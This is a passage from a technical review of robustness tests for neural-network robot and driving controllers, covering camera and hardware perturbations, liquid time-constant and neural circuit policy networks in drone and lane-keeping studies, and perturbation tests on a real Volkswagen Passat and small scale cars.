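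On the other eight changes, the two networks were within 0.02 of each other, including on the twisted wrist camera, which the additional training hadn't covered. Training with one camera didn't carry over to another on the same arm, or to faults that leave the image unchanged. On a benchmark consisting only of scene-camera changes, OFT-Plus would have appeared much more robust than the other network.

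Cui and colleagues had also retrained OpenVLA-OFT on altered cameras. The two retrained networks kept about 76% and 71% of normal success on an early version of the benchmark, compared with 79% for the original. Both performed better under camera changes on the tasks used for retraining, but one network's success on unaltered long tasks dropped to 69%. The mix of training data seems to have caused this drop, since giving the long tasks a larger share raised the figure to 85%, though it also removed most of the camera gains.

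### Several changes at once

LIBERO-RIG changes one thing per episode, on one type of arm, in simulation. Real setups tend to change in several ways at once. For example, moving a robot to another table changes the base position, the table height and probably the camera angle.

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each pair. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. They use a covariance as their measure of interaction. Some algebra shows that it is negative exactly when

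s₁₁/s₀₀ < (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀).

If one change leaves a network with 80% of its normal success rate and another leaves it with 70%, independent effects would leave it with 56% under both. The measure was consistently negative, so the network did worse than independence would predict. Multiplying the separate results from LIBERO-RIG may therefore overestimate how well a robot with two faults would perform, although the pairs that Fei and colleagues tested included neither miscalibration nor a wrong control rate.

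The severity levels are not based on measured wear or drift. Cui and colleagues chose small first steps, such as a 2° camera twist and a 1 cm shift of the base, but don't claim that real robots drift by these amounts. Maintenance records could provide realistic sizes and show which faults occur together. Testing only those combinations would save a lot of computing, because testing all 55 pairs of hardware changes at a single severity level would take 100,000 episodes per model, almost as many as the entire benchmark takes now.

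## Comparing network designs under the same perturbations

The models in LIBERO-RIG differed in their training data, inputs and action formats, so their scores don't show how much network design contributes to robustness. To isolate the effect of design, researchers train several networks on the same recordings and test them under the same perturbations. Much of this work on cars and drones concerns small networks modelled loosely on a worm's nervous system. Their developers describe these networks as unusually robust.

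### Neurons with a variable time constant

Most of these networks are recurrent, like the lane keeper that Quan and colleagues verified, so a command can depend on what the camera showed a second ago. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard type, learned gates determine how much of the old state to keep at each step. In a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), each neuron follows a differential equation and approaches a target value at a rate set by a fixed time constant, τ. After τ seconds, the neuron has covered about 63% of the distance.

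Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, in *Liquid Time-Constant Networks*, let the time constant vary with the input. The state x of a neuron follows

dx/dt = −(1/τ + g)x + gA,

where A is a learned constant and g is the output of a small neural network that receives the current input and state. As *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) explains, the term in brackets is the reciprocal of an effective time constant:

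τ_eff = 1/(1/τ + g).

If g stayed constant, x would settle at A·g·τ_eff. With τ = 1 s and A = 1, a g of 0.25 gives an effective time constant of 0.8 s and a final value of 0.2, while a g of 9 gives a time constant of 0.1 s and a final value of 0.9. The same neuron could therefore respond slowly on a straight road and eight times faster at the start of a bend.

A faster neuron also lets more noise through. If noise shifts the target value at random 20 times a second, the state fluctuates about 18% as much as the target when the time constant is 0.8 s, and about 49% as much when it is 0.1 s. If image noise happens to raise g, the neuron filters less as the noise increases. The equation therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, because training has to produce a suitable g.

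Other networks, such as LSTMs, also have variable time constants. An LSTM computes its forget gate from its input, and the gate keeps a share φ of the state at each step. If each step lasts Δt, the time constant is −Δt/log φ. At 20 frames per second, this is about 1 s for φ = 0.95 and 0.07 s for φ = 0.5. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) also identifies a forget gate in a version of the liquid equation.

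Solving the differential equation numerically takes many small steps. In *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2021), the developers replaced the solver with a formula that needs only one pass:

x(t) = s·G + (1 − s)·H, with s = σ(−F·t).

F, G and H are the outputs of three networks that share their first layers, and σ is the sigmoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1. At t = 0, the formula mixes G and H equally, and if F is positive, the mix gradually shifts to H as t increases. According to the survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (Cantini, 2026), these closed-form continuous-time (CfC) networks match the accuracy of the originals with much less computation. A later variant, the liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance (LRC) network, adds a second variable quantity, which damps oscillations better.

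### Nineteen neurons behind a camera network

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) steered a car with a network of 19 liquid neurons and 253 connections. The network, called a neural circuit policy (NCP), has sparse, layered wiring inspired by that of the worm *C. elegans*. A convolutional network reduces each camera image to 32 features, which pass through 12 interneurons and six command neurons to a single motor neuron.

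The 19 neurons are only a small part of the controller. AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) gives 75,000 trainable parameters for the whole controller, while the 19-neuron circuit in Farsang and colleagues' version has 1,833. If the original circuit was similar in size, about 98% of the controller's parameters were in the camera network. Yuan (2020) reports that the whole controller was still 63 times smaller than the convolutional network it was compared with.

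The researchers trained the networks on recordings of human driving. None of the networks, including the worm-inspired circuit, transferred well from public roads to the private test track, which had narrower roads and no lane markings, so the researchers retrained them all on recordings from that track. They compared the circuit with a convolutional network without memory, a 64-neuron LSTM and a 64-neuron CT-RNN, and added random noise with a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to the camera images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these variances correspond to standard deviations of 0.32, 0.45 and 0.55.

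The LSTM had the lowest error on recorded drives but didn't drive properly under these disturbances. Lechner and colleagues report that the circuit was more robust than the larger networks. Here again, the networks' ranking in a model-level test didn't match their ranking on the road.

However, the comparison depends on how well they trained the LSTM. They didn't search the training settings exhaustively and acknowledge that a systematic search could presumably improve the results. They also chose by hand which saved weights to use in the car, weighing low validation error (the error on recordings kept out of training) against how well they expected the network to generalise. Block and colleagues' experiments showed that a controller's return can change sharply from one saved version to the next, so this choice could have affected the ranking.

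### Flying to a red chair

In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) used a human pilot's demonstrations in a wood to train networks to fly a drone towards an object using only camera images. In the main test, the drone started about 10 m from a red camping chair. A flight counted as a success if the drone came within 2 m and kept the chair in the centre of the picture for 10 seconds.

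The researchers tested six networks, flying each one 40 times in each of four places. Two were in the wood, one at the training spot and one nearby. The others were a campus lawn with buildings in view and a brick patio with several other chairs, some of them red. Two of the networks, ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE, combine a recurrent network with a learned differential equation. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) filters a sequence of frames without a recurrent state. The table gives the number of successful flights out of 40.

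| Network | Training spot | Nearby spot | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 |
| NCP | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 |
| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| TCN | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The CfC network's results are the best evidence for the robustness of liquid networks. It succeeded in 36 of 40 flights on the lawn and 27 on the patio, compared with 25 and 11 for the LSTM, and chance would rarely produce gaps this large. Chahine and colleagues write that only liquid networks are this robust, and that both forms are, but the NCP succeeded in only 23 flights on the lawn, two fewer than the LSTM. The TCN hadn't learned the task even at the training spot, so its failures are not evidence about robustness.

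In a further test in the wood, the drone started farther away than in any demonstration. From 20 m, the CfC network reached the chair in nine of ten flights and the NCP in five. The ODE-RNN succeeded once and the LSTM never did, although it had succeeded in all ten flights from 10 m. From 30 m, the CfC network succeeded twice and the NCP once. (The same table gives the TCN a success rate of 5% from 10 m, which is impossible with ten flights.)

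The two liquid networks also differed in which changes they tolerated. On the lawn, turning the chair by 90° reduced the CfC network's success rate by about 10% and the NCP's by about 40%. Covering half of the chair with a black curtain reduced the CfC network's success rate by about 30% but slightly raised the NCP's. The LSTM's success rate fell by at least half in both cases. On a course with three target chairs and several decoys, the CfC network completed 70% of its 20 runs, and the LSTM completed 30%.

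Outdoor tests can't give every network the same light and wind. The weather on the course with decoys is particularly unclear, because the paper describes both extremely bright sunlight and a cloudy day.

Chahine and colleagues also tested the networks on recorded flights. They changed the noise, brightness, contrast or colour saturation of the images, added up the velocities that each network commanded, and measured how far the resulting path ended from the unperturbed one. The CfC network's path moved least under all four kinds of change. Among the non-liquid networks, the LSTM was one of the least affected, but it lost the chair in every flight from 20 m. The result on recorded images didn't carry over to those flights because a distant chair in the shade is a different problem from an altered picture of a nearby one.

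All the networks had also trained on milder versions of the same image changes, so this test was closer to their training conditions than the patio flights were.

### Chemical and electrical synapses

The drone experiments compare whole designs that differ in both neurons and wiring. Farsang and colleagues varied the two separately in lane keeping. In their model of an electrical synapse, current flows in proportion to the difference between two neurons' potentials, and this leads to the ordinary CT-RNN. In a chemical synapse, the sending neuron opens channels in the receiving one, and the current is

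w·S(a·y + b)·(E − x).

Here y and x are the potentials of the sending and receiving neurons, w is the maximum conductance, and the sigmoid S gives the probability that the channels are open. E is the fixed potential at which the current stops. The liquid network is derived from this model.

They trained the networks on recordings of human driving in summer and winter, plus extra examples of the car recovering from a wrong angle. The training images had no added noise. They tested the networks in VISTA, a closed-loop simulator that builds new camera views from real recordings, with 125 runs for each combination of season and noise level. The table gives the share of runs at noise variance 0.2 in which the car left the road.

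| Network | Parameters | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, NCP wiring, 19 neurons | 1,833 | 11% | 1% |
| Liquid, fully connected, 19 neurons | 6,365 | 18% | 2% |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring, 19 neurons | 482 | 20% | 8% |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring, 64 neurons | 1,828 | 5% | 3% |
| CT-RNN, fully connected, 64 neurons | 8,320 | 68% | 25% |

With 19 neurons and the same wiring, the liquid network crashed less often than the CT-RNN, but it had nearly four times as many parameters. With about 1,830 parameters each, the liquid network crashed in 14 summer runs and one winter run, and the CT-RNN crashed in six summer runs and four winter runs. These differences are too small to rank the two, though the CT-RNN, which has the simpler neuron, had fewer crashes in total (10 against 15). When the parameter counts match, the crash rates therefore don't support Farsang and colleagues' conclusion that chemical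 synapses lead to more robust behaviour.

The wiring seems to matter more. Sparse wiring reduced the 64-neuron CT-RNN's crash rate in summer from 68% to 5%. It also removed more than three quarters of the parameters, so the benefit might come partly from the network being smaller. Testing a randomly wired network with the same number of connections would show whether the worm-like layers themselves have any advantage.

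At variance 0.1, only the fully connected CT-RNN crashed. The other four networks completed all 125 runs in each season. If the runs were independent, this rules out crash rates above about 2.4% at 95% confidence. The comparison at variance 0.2 therefore depends on noise strong enough to make even the better networks crash, which is more than a normally working camera would produce in daylight.

Farsang and colleagues also measured smoothness as the largest rate at which the predicted road curvature changed over time. Without noise, liquid networks were mostly smoother. But in summer, the fully connected CT-RNN tied for the smoothest driving even though it crashed most often under noise, so smoothness does not guarantee that a network's commands are correct.

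### What attention maps measure

Many of these studies add attention maps, also called saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly influence the controller. They mostly use VisualBackProp, which averages the outputs of each convolutional layer into one picture. It then enlarges the deepest layer's picture to the size of the one before, multiplies the two, and repeats this until it reaches the first layer. Areas that produce strong outputs in every layer appear bright.

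To measure whether noise changes the map, researchers compare the maps with and without noise using the structural similarity index. For two maps with means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, it is

(2m₁m₂ + k₁)(2c + k₂) / [(m₁² + m₂² + k₁)(v₁ + v₂ + k₂)],

where k₁ and k₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Programs usually calculate it over small windows and take the average. Identical maps score 1.

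A controller can score high without using the marked area correctly. VisualBackProp computes the map from the camera network's layers alone, so the map would stay the same if the recurrent circuit behind them were replaced with one that steers the opposite way. A camera network that marked the same patch in every image would score 1 under any noise.

In the drone study, some of the LSTM's maps clearly marked the chair while the drone flew away from it. In the lane-keeping comparison, the liquid network with NCP wiring had the most stable maps under noise but crashed in more summer runs than the CT-RNN of equal size. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) reports that LRC networks keep the most similar maps in lane keeping at both 0.1 and 0.2 variance. Given the drone and lane-keeping results, map similarity alone is weak evidence that LRC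 networks stay on the road.

Chahine and colleagues connect their maps to the stronger claim that liquid networks capture the causes of the pilot's actions. They cite a proof that the liquid equation belongs to a class of dynamic causal models, which can represent the effects of outside interventions. The proof concerns only what the equation can represent, so a liquid network can still learn to follow the grass instead of the chair. Testing the claim requires changing the possible causes. For example, an experimenter could cover the chair, then cover everything else instead, and check whether the commands change only when the chair is covered. The curtain experiment partly tests the claim, because it alters the target and measures actual flights.

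### A small car with a depth camera

*Depth Matters* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that favours the LSTM. A human drove a one-tenth-scale car around indoor tracks at up to 0.9 m/s while the car's camera, which also measured depth, recorded about 100,000 frames. The researchers combined five ways of processing the images with four recurrent networks (LSTM, the original liquid network, CfC and LRC) and trained each of the 20 combinations from three random starts.

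On recorded drives, the LSTM had the lowest error with four of the five image processors. The researchers then tried 14 of the 20 combinations of network and image processor on a new track, where four completed five laps without a crash. Two of these used an LSTM, one a CfC network and one an LRC network. The combination with the lowest error on the recorded drives also used an LSTM, but it crashed on the new track.

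When the researchers added noise of variance 0.1, only one of the four networks kept driving, an LSTM that received depth as a fourth image channel. It also completed its laps without crashing at variances of 0.2 and 0.3, although the similarity between its attention maps with and without noise fell from 0.86 to 0.75 and then 0.67 as the noise increased.

This doesn't show that LSTMs are more robust than liquid networks in general. The other surviving LSTM, which used depth to adjust where its image filters took their samples, crashed under the noise, so either the way the network processed depth affected the result or chance did. The CfC and LRC networks that crashed also had different image processors from the winner. Testing all four recurrent networks with the winner's image processor, under the same noise and with several trained copies of each, would separate the effect of the recurrent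 network from that of the image processor.

The evidence about dropped frames is weaker. The onboard computer was too slow for the winning LSTM and dropped about seven of the 30 frames per second, but the car still completed its laps, including those with added noise. The researchers later ran the network on all the recorded frames and found a similar distribution of steering changes. But they didn't vary the number of dropped frames or compare the four networks under the same frame losses. Losing a frame also has little effect at 0.9 m/s, because the car moves only 3 cm between frames, compared with a metre at 30 m/s.

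### Equal training, size and independence

The drone study tuned the competing designs most carefully. For each design, an automatic search tried up to 40 combinations of settings and chose the one with the lowest combined training and validation error, although the researchers fixed some settings by hand. The designs therefore received similar tuning, but the search selected settings by their error on recordings, a measure that had misled researchers about the LSTM in the 2020 study.

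It also produced only one network per design. The 40 flights in each place estimate how reliable that one set of weights is, and another training run might produce a better or worse network. Flying five separately trained copies eight times each would take the same number of flights and show how much the copies differ. Farsang and colleagues trained five networks of each type when they measured validation error, but they don't say how they divided the 125 test runs among those networks.

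Differences in network size make some comparisons harder to interpret. The LSTMs in the 2020 and 2025 studies had 64 units, against 19 neurons in the NCPs, and the larger network did worse on the full-size car but better on the small one. Chahine and colleagues cite a theorem suggesting that worst-case robustness needs at least n × d parameters for n training examples with d values each. For ten thousand of their 144-by-256-pixel colour images, that would be about 1.1 billion parameters, too many to fit comfortably on the drone's computer, and they argue for small liquid networks instead. In the synapse comparison, the network with the most parameters crashed most often, whereas Cyranka and colleagues found that larger controllers were more robust in simple balancing tasks.

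Each of the four studies that tested driving or flight in detail had at least one of the liquid network's inventors as an author. Some of the drone study's authors had also filed for a provisional patent on part of the work. This doesn't make the results wrong, and *Depth Matters*, which reported the unfavourable result, was itself co-authored by one of the inventors. But the claim that liquid networks are more robust still needs to be tested in a lane-keeping or drone comparison by researchers with no stake in the design.

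### Other biological circuits and spiking networks

Work on robot arms provides some support for biological wiring. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) places a detailed model of a worm circuit, which is not a liquid network, between a visual encoder and a decoder that produces arm movements. To find the source of the robustness, the researchers kept the encoder and decoder but replaced the circuit with other networks, including an LSTM, a transformer and a reservoir (a recurrent network with fixed random connections). Under moderate noise (standard deviation 0.15), the speed of the circuit's motor states differed from its noise-free profile by 0.03, compared with 0.62 for an ordinary feedforward network.

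This isolates the core better than the drone experiments did. The reservoir is a particularly useful comparison because it tests whether any fixed circuit would be enough, and its states also drifted under noise. But the measure compares each network's internal states under noise with its own states without noise, so a core that hardly responded to the camera would also score well. Task success under noise therefore matters more.

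Each neuron in a spiking network adds up its inputs, loses part of the total at each step and sends a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. *SpikingNav* (2026), a study of robot navigation, proves that small perturbations don't change the pulses as long as the perturbations' accumulated effect stays below the total's distance from the threshold. Suppose a neuron keeps 80% of its total from one step to the next and noise adds at most 0.01 per step. The accumulated error never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05, so a neuron that always stays more than 0.05 from its threshold fires exactly as it would without noise.

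The argument resembles the one for controllers that choose from a short list of actions and has the same limit. A tiny error can make a neuron close to its threshold gain or lose a pulse, and in a large network some neurons are likely to be near their thresholds at any moment.

### Altering the weights and time constants

The drone, synapse and small-car studies perturb images or scenes but not the trained weights or time constants. Under the liquid equation, errors in τ could matter in some situations and not in others. In the example at the start of this section, increasing τ by 20% raises both the effective time constant and the final value by about 15% when g is 0.25, but by less than 2% when g is 9. A test on a winding road might therefore miss an error that appears on a long straight one. Errors in the weights that determine g would have a different pattern.

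*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for testing weight changes, using a simulated rat whose controller imitates spinal cord circuits. The researchers multiply each connection weight in the rhythm-generating part by 1 + σz, where z is a random number with a standard deviation of 1. They raise σ from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025 and run 30 trials at each level for each of three trained controllers, without retraining them. In separate tests, they gradually reduce the activity of particular cell types to zero, which resembles a component failure more than rounding of the weights.

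They also prevent the noise from changing the sign of any weight. This makes sense for a biological model, in which the sign distinguishes excitation from inhibition, but it excludes the sign flips that a memory fault can cause. A liquid neural network used for lane keeping would need both tests, ideally repeated with camera noise, because a weight error that is harmless on clear images may leave the controller too little margin in fog.

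## Perturbation tests on a real car

In July 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues published a test on a full-size car that covered far more kinds of disturbance than the drone flights and small-car laps in the previous section. They used 72 perturbations, 41 for camera images and 31 for the point clouds produced by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. They applied these first to recordings, then on the car's own computers, and finally while the car was driving. The camera perturbations come from the same library as those in the simulated lane-keeping tests.

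The tests used a Volkswagen Passat on a 450 m public street with three bends, no lane markings, and parked cars that stuck out into the right-hand lane. The car drove at a constant 20 km/h (5.6 m/s).

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving systems. The first was a DAVE-2-style network that steers from camera images, which they trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street. The second was a conventional program that groups nearby LiDAR points into obstacles, plans a path around them and steers along it. As described, it contains no neural network, so its results are evidence about perturbed sensors but not about neural network controllers.

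### From recordings to the street

The model-level test used a 128-second recording of an ordinary drive, with 3,840 camera images and 640 LiDAR point clouds. Lambertenghi and colleagues perturbed the images at all five camera severity levels and the point clouds at all three LiDAR levels. For the camera network, they measured the mean squared difference between the steering-wheel angles it commanded with and without the perturbation. For the LiDAR program, they measured retention, the share of obstacles detected without the perturbation that it still detected with it.

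In the hardware-in-the-loop test, they replayed recordings on the stationary car's computers and measured only how long each perturbation took to compute. They excluded any perturbation that took longer than the interval between inputs, which is 33 ms for images and 200 ms for point clouds. This removed five camera perturbations, including fog and zoom blur, and 11 LiDAR perturbations. Two detailed models of snow took 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud.

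They therefore wrote simpler versions of the weather effects. In these, a point at distance d survives with probability

e^(−αd),

and the program adds some false reflections close to the sensor. With α = 0.01 per metre, 90% of the points survive at 10 m and 37% at 100 m. The simple versions took less than 4 ms. Lambertenghi and colleagues call some of them more effective than the detailed models, meaning that they removed more detections. The simple fog left 77% of detections, compared with 88% and 95% for the two detailed fog models. This could equally mean that the simple fog is too harsh, since they didn't compare it with LiDAR data from real fog.

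In the closed-loop test, a program altered the live sensor data while the Passat drove, using 36 camera perturbations and 20 LiDAR perturbations. *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) had already inserted virtual road users into the live camera images of a real self-driving car to test it safely in dangerous traffic.

Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the failures into five types. In an erratic start, the steering swings so much between frames that the run can't begin. In understeer, the car turns too little in a bend and drifts outward, and in oversteer it turns too sharply. The other two types are leaving the road on a straight section and colliding with an obstacle such as a parked car. The researchers don't say whether anyone braked before the collisions.

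To save time, they started each perturbation at its highest severity. If the car finished the route, they moved on to the next perturbation, and if it failed, they lowered the severity until it succeeded. This assumes that a higher level is always harder, which wasn't true on the recordings. An overlay of detected edges disturbed the steering most at the lowest levels, and simulated lightning did at a middle level. They tested the car on each of these only at the highest level, 5, and it passed both tests.

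### Where the recordings were misleading

At the highest severity, the car failed under 15 of the 36 camera perturbations and 16 of the 20 LiDAR perturbations. The table shows some of the mismatches with the recorded data. The middle column gives averages over all severity levels.

| Perturbation | Effect on recorded data | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | Squared steering difference 0.23 | Oversteered at levels 3, 4 and 5 |
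| Simulated raindrops | Squared steering difference 0.80 | Finished at level 5 |
| Pixelation | Squared steering difference 0.10 | Oversteered at level 5 |
| LiDAR thinning | 74% of detections kept | Finished at the highest level |
| LiDAR uniform noise | 94% of detections kept | Collided at the highest level |
| The same noise, only on obstacles | 97% of detections kept | Collided at all three levels |

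The steering differences are in squared radians, which makes them look smaller than they are. For glass blur, 0.23 corresponds to about 27° at the steering wheel, or nearly 2° at the front wheels with a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1. Raindrops changed the steering-wheel angle by about 51°, yet the car finished the route.

The recordings predicted failures on the street well only for the camera perturbations with the largest and smallest effects. Of the perturbations that ran fast enough for the street, the six with the largest average effect on recorded steering all caused failures at three or more levels, and the eight with the smallest effect caused none. Nine of the 22 in between made the car fail at level 5. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, had found a similar pattern in simulation. Large errors on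 stored images always led to severe safety violations, but many violations occurred without large errors.

Lambertenghi and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.56 between the steering difference on recordings and failure on the street, and 0.40 between lost LiDAR detections and failure. They also found no overlap between the five worst combinations of camera perturbation and severity on the recordings and the five worst on the street, but this is weak evidence that the two tests disagree. They seem to have driven each combination only once, so its failure rate is either 0% or 100%, and 36 combinations tie for worst on the street. Even if the recordings' five worst combinations all failed on the street, five chosen at random from the 36 would include none of them about 45% of the time.

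### What an average hides

One reason for the mismatch is that a large error can be too brief to affect the average much. With pixelation, the largest average squared difference at any severity level was 0.39, but at one moment the network turned the wheel 2.94 rad (168°) away from its normal command. If the wheel were 168° off for nearly six seconds, long enough to steer into a parked car, and exactly right for the rest of the 128-second recording, the average would still be 0.39.

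A small constant error can also do harm, as in the invented lane keeper example. Suppose the Passat's steering wheel is turned 0.13 rad (7.5°) too far to the left. The squared error is only 0.017, near the bottom of the range in this study. With a 15-to-1 steering ratio and a wheelbase of 2.8 m, the car moves 0.6 m sideways within 20 m if nothing corrects it.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, described this effect in an early study using the CARLA simulator. They tried several alternatives to the mean squared error. One of them adds up the signed errors over a period, weighted by the car's speed v, before taking the size of the sum:

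average of |Σ (correct angle − predicted angle)·v|.

At constant speed, the sum over ten frames is zero if the error alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, but equals the speed if the error stays at +0.1. The mean squared error is 0.01 in both cases. The best alternatives to the mean squared error correlated over 60% better with driving performance. Recordings from side-facing cameras also helped, since a forward-facing camera on a well-driven car rarely shows what the road looks like when the car is off course. Applying the summed measure to the Passat recordings would take almost no effort and might explain some of the 22 unclear cases.

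Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the LiDAR program's failures to intermittent detection of obstacles. They saw parked cars disappear and reappear between point clouds, which could make the planner change its path repeatedly or steer into a car it had briefly lost. In the runs that finished, the program detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m, even under uniform noise. But if it missed an obstacle in six of 100 clouds, the car would travel 1.1 m without detecting it during each isolated miss, and 6.7 m, more than the car's own length, if all six misses came in a row.

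The explanation is plausible but not well tested, because this detection rate covers only runs without a failure. Counting consecutive missed detections in the runs that ended in a collision would test the explanation directly.

Retention also doesn't count false detections. If noise creates a phantom obstacle and the planner swerves around it, the program still has all its original detections and scores 100%. This might explain why, even at the severity where it finished with uniform noise, the car had an average cross-track error of 2.77 (presumably in metres), enough to put it in the oncoming lane on many streets.

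### Real rain, glare and mud

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the camera network. They added one copy of each training image with a randomly chosen perturbation and severity, and kept the original steering command. They tested the original and retrained networks on the full street three times in each of five conditions, alternating between the networks. The table gives the number of completed runs.

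| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original completed only one. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference, although 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. In ordinary conditions, the retrained network also stayed closer to the reference path (an average cross-track error of 1.02, compared with 1.18 for the original) and steered more smoothly, whereas in the earlier simulator experiment retraining had made driving on clean roads less smooth.

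The experiment is also better controlled than the simulator experiment, because the only new data were the perturbed images. In the simulator experiment, the retraining data contained new roads and corrections for the network's own mistakes. However, the retrained network had about twice as many images to learn from, and there was only one network of each kind. Another network trained for equally long on unperturbed copies of the images would show how much the perturbations contributed.

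The retraining perturbations included artificial raindrops, glare and splatter, so three of the four difficult conditions weren't entirely new to the network. No perturbation imitated the fourth, a wet road. The retrained network also did better on the wet road, but if the two networks were equally good, chance would produce a lead at least this large about one time in five.

The same runs also show that an engineer who relied on simulated raindrops would have wrongly concluded that the original network could drive in rain. The car had finished its route with simulated raindrops at the highest severity, but with real raindrops it failed in all three runs, after 35% to 61% of the street. The simulated tests used a shorter route that started 70 m further along, but the failures with real raindrops happened after that point.

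Artificial glare appeared to match real glare better. The car understeered with the glare filter at levels 3 to 5, and it collided in all three runs in real sun. But two of those collisions happened about 60 m into the street, before the start of the shorter route, so the filter and the sun may have exposed different weaknesses.

### One street and one run per result

Lambertenghi and colleagues report 119 runs in the closed-loop perturbation tests, and the results table lists about 120 outcomes, so nearly every outcome comes from a single drive. The car's success with simulated raindrops could have been luck. The glass blur result is stronger evidence because the car failed at three levels, but the failures cluster at a few places along the street. JPEG compression and objects pasted over the image also made the car oversteer at three levels each, after a similar distance. All nine failures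 may have happened at the same bend, in which case they are as much evidence about the bend as about the perturbations.

The study reports more than 48 hours of real driving, but most of this can't have been test runs. At 20 km/h, the 149 test runs, including those with the retrained network, would take less than three and a half hours.

It also gives no results for an unperturbed run on the shorter route, so readers cannot tell how much of the cross-track error came from the perturbation. The errors in the successful camera runs ranged from 0.35 to 1.29, while the same network averaged 1.18 on the full street in ordinary conditions.

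Comparing the camera network with the LiDAR program is harder still. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested them on different days and slightly different routes, and the parked cars may have moved in between. Some LiDAR perturbations also caused a noticeable delay. Adding noise only to obstacles took 115 ms per cloud on average, during which the car moved 0.6 m. Another perturbation, which cut out parts of the cloud, took just as long and caused no failure, so delay alone can't explain the failures.

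The text numbers the LiDAR severity levels in the opposite order from the table, so they are easy to misread. According to the text, uniform noise caused a collision at level 1, which sounds like the mildest, but the table shows a success in the second position and the collision in the third. Testing started at the highest severity and stopped at the first success, so the third position must be the strongest. Six LiDAR perturbations caused failures at all three levels, so the claim that some cause failures even at the lowest severity is still correct.

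The camera network had also trained on the street where it was tested, though in a different season. Its results may not apply to an unfamiliar street or a higher speed.

### Small cars in simulation and on real tracks

The Passat study didn't include a simulator, but earlier experiments with small cars compared simulated and physical driving. *Mind the Gap!* tested a 1:16-scale Donkey Car on an 11-metre indoor track and on a simulated copy of the track. It ran three networks with 19 image corruptions at five severity levels, which made 285 combinations in each setting. The outcome was equally bad in both settings for 58% of combinations, worse on the real car for 27% and worse in simulation for 15%.

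The car left the track at least briefly in similar numbers of real and simulated runs (206 and 197), but it failed to return in 191 real runs, compared with 152 simulated ones. Of 86 combinations that caused no problem in simulation, 25 caused a failure on the real track. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers trained separate versions of the networks on real and simulated images.

As on the Passat, steering commands were a poor guide to the car's path. On clean images, the real and simulated cars had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles, but their distributions of cross-track errors differed. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) cites the matching steering angles to support using the Donkey Car simulator as a digital twin, a faithful virtual copy of the physical car. The difference in cross-track errors is a reason to be more cautious about treating the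 simulator this way.

Adversarial perturbations affected the real car less than the simulated one, the opposite of the result for ordinary corruptions. In 36 comparisons using a pattern optimised to push the steering one way, the real car never did worse than the simulated one, and it did better in 16. One network completed all 12 of its real runs under attack but only 4 of its simulated ones. The researchers suggest that variation and noise in real images make the pattern less effective.

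They also tried to reduce the number of physical tests. They ran each network several times on the same simulated image with random neurons switched off, and used the spread of its outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the 86 successful simulated runs on the real track would have found 21 of the 25 failures. They report that this would miss 5% of severe failures, but they calculated that figure by dividing the four missed failures by all 86 runs. There were 21 severe failures, and the method missed four of them, or 19%.

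*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) investigates where such gaps come from by replacing parts of the real test with simulation. A small car had to avoid obstacles on indoor tracks, controlled by either a neural network that used camera images or a program that used LiDAR. In one setup, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data, and in another, it received real sensor data with simulated obstacles added. (The paper calls the first setup "vehicle-in-the-loop", but the Passat study uses that term for altered data from real sensors.) The table gives the number of failed runs.

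| System and track | Fully real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real sensors, simulated obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR program, harder layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

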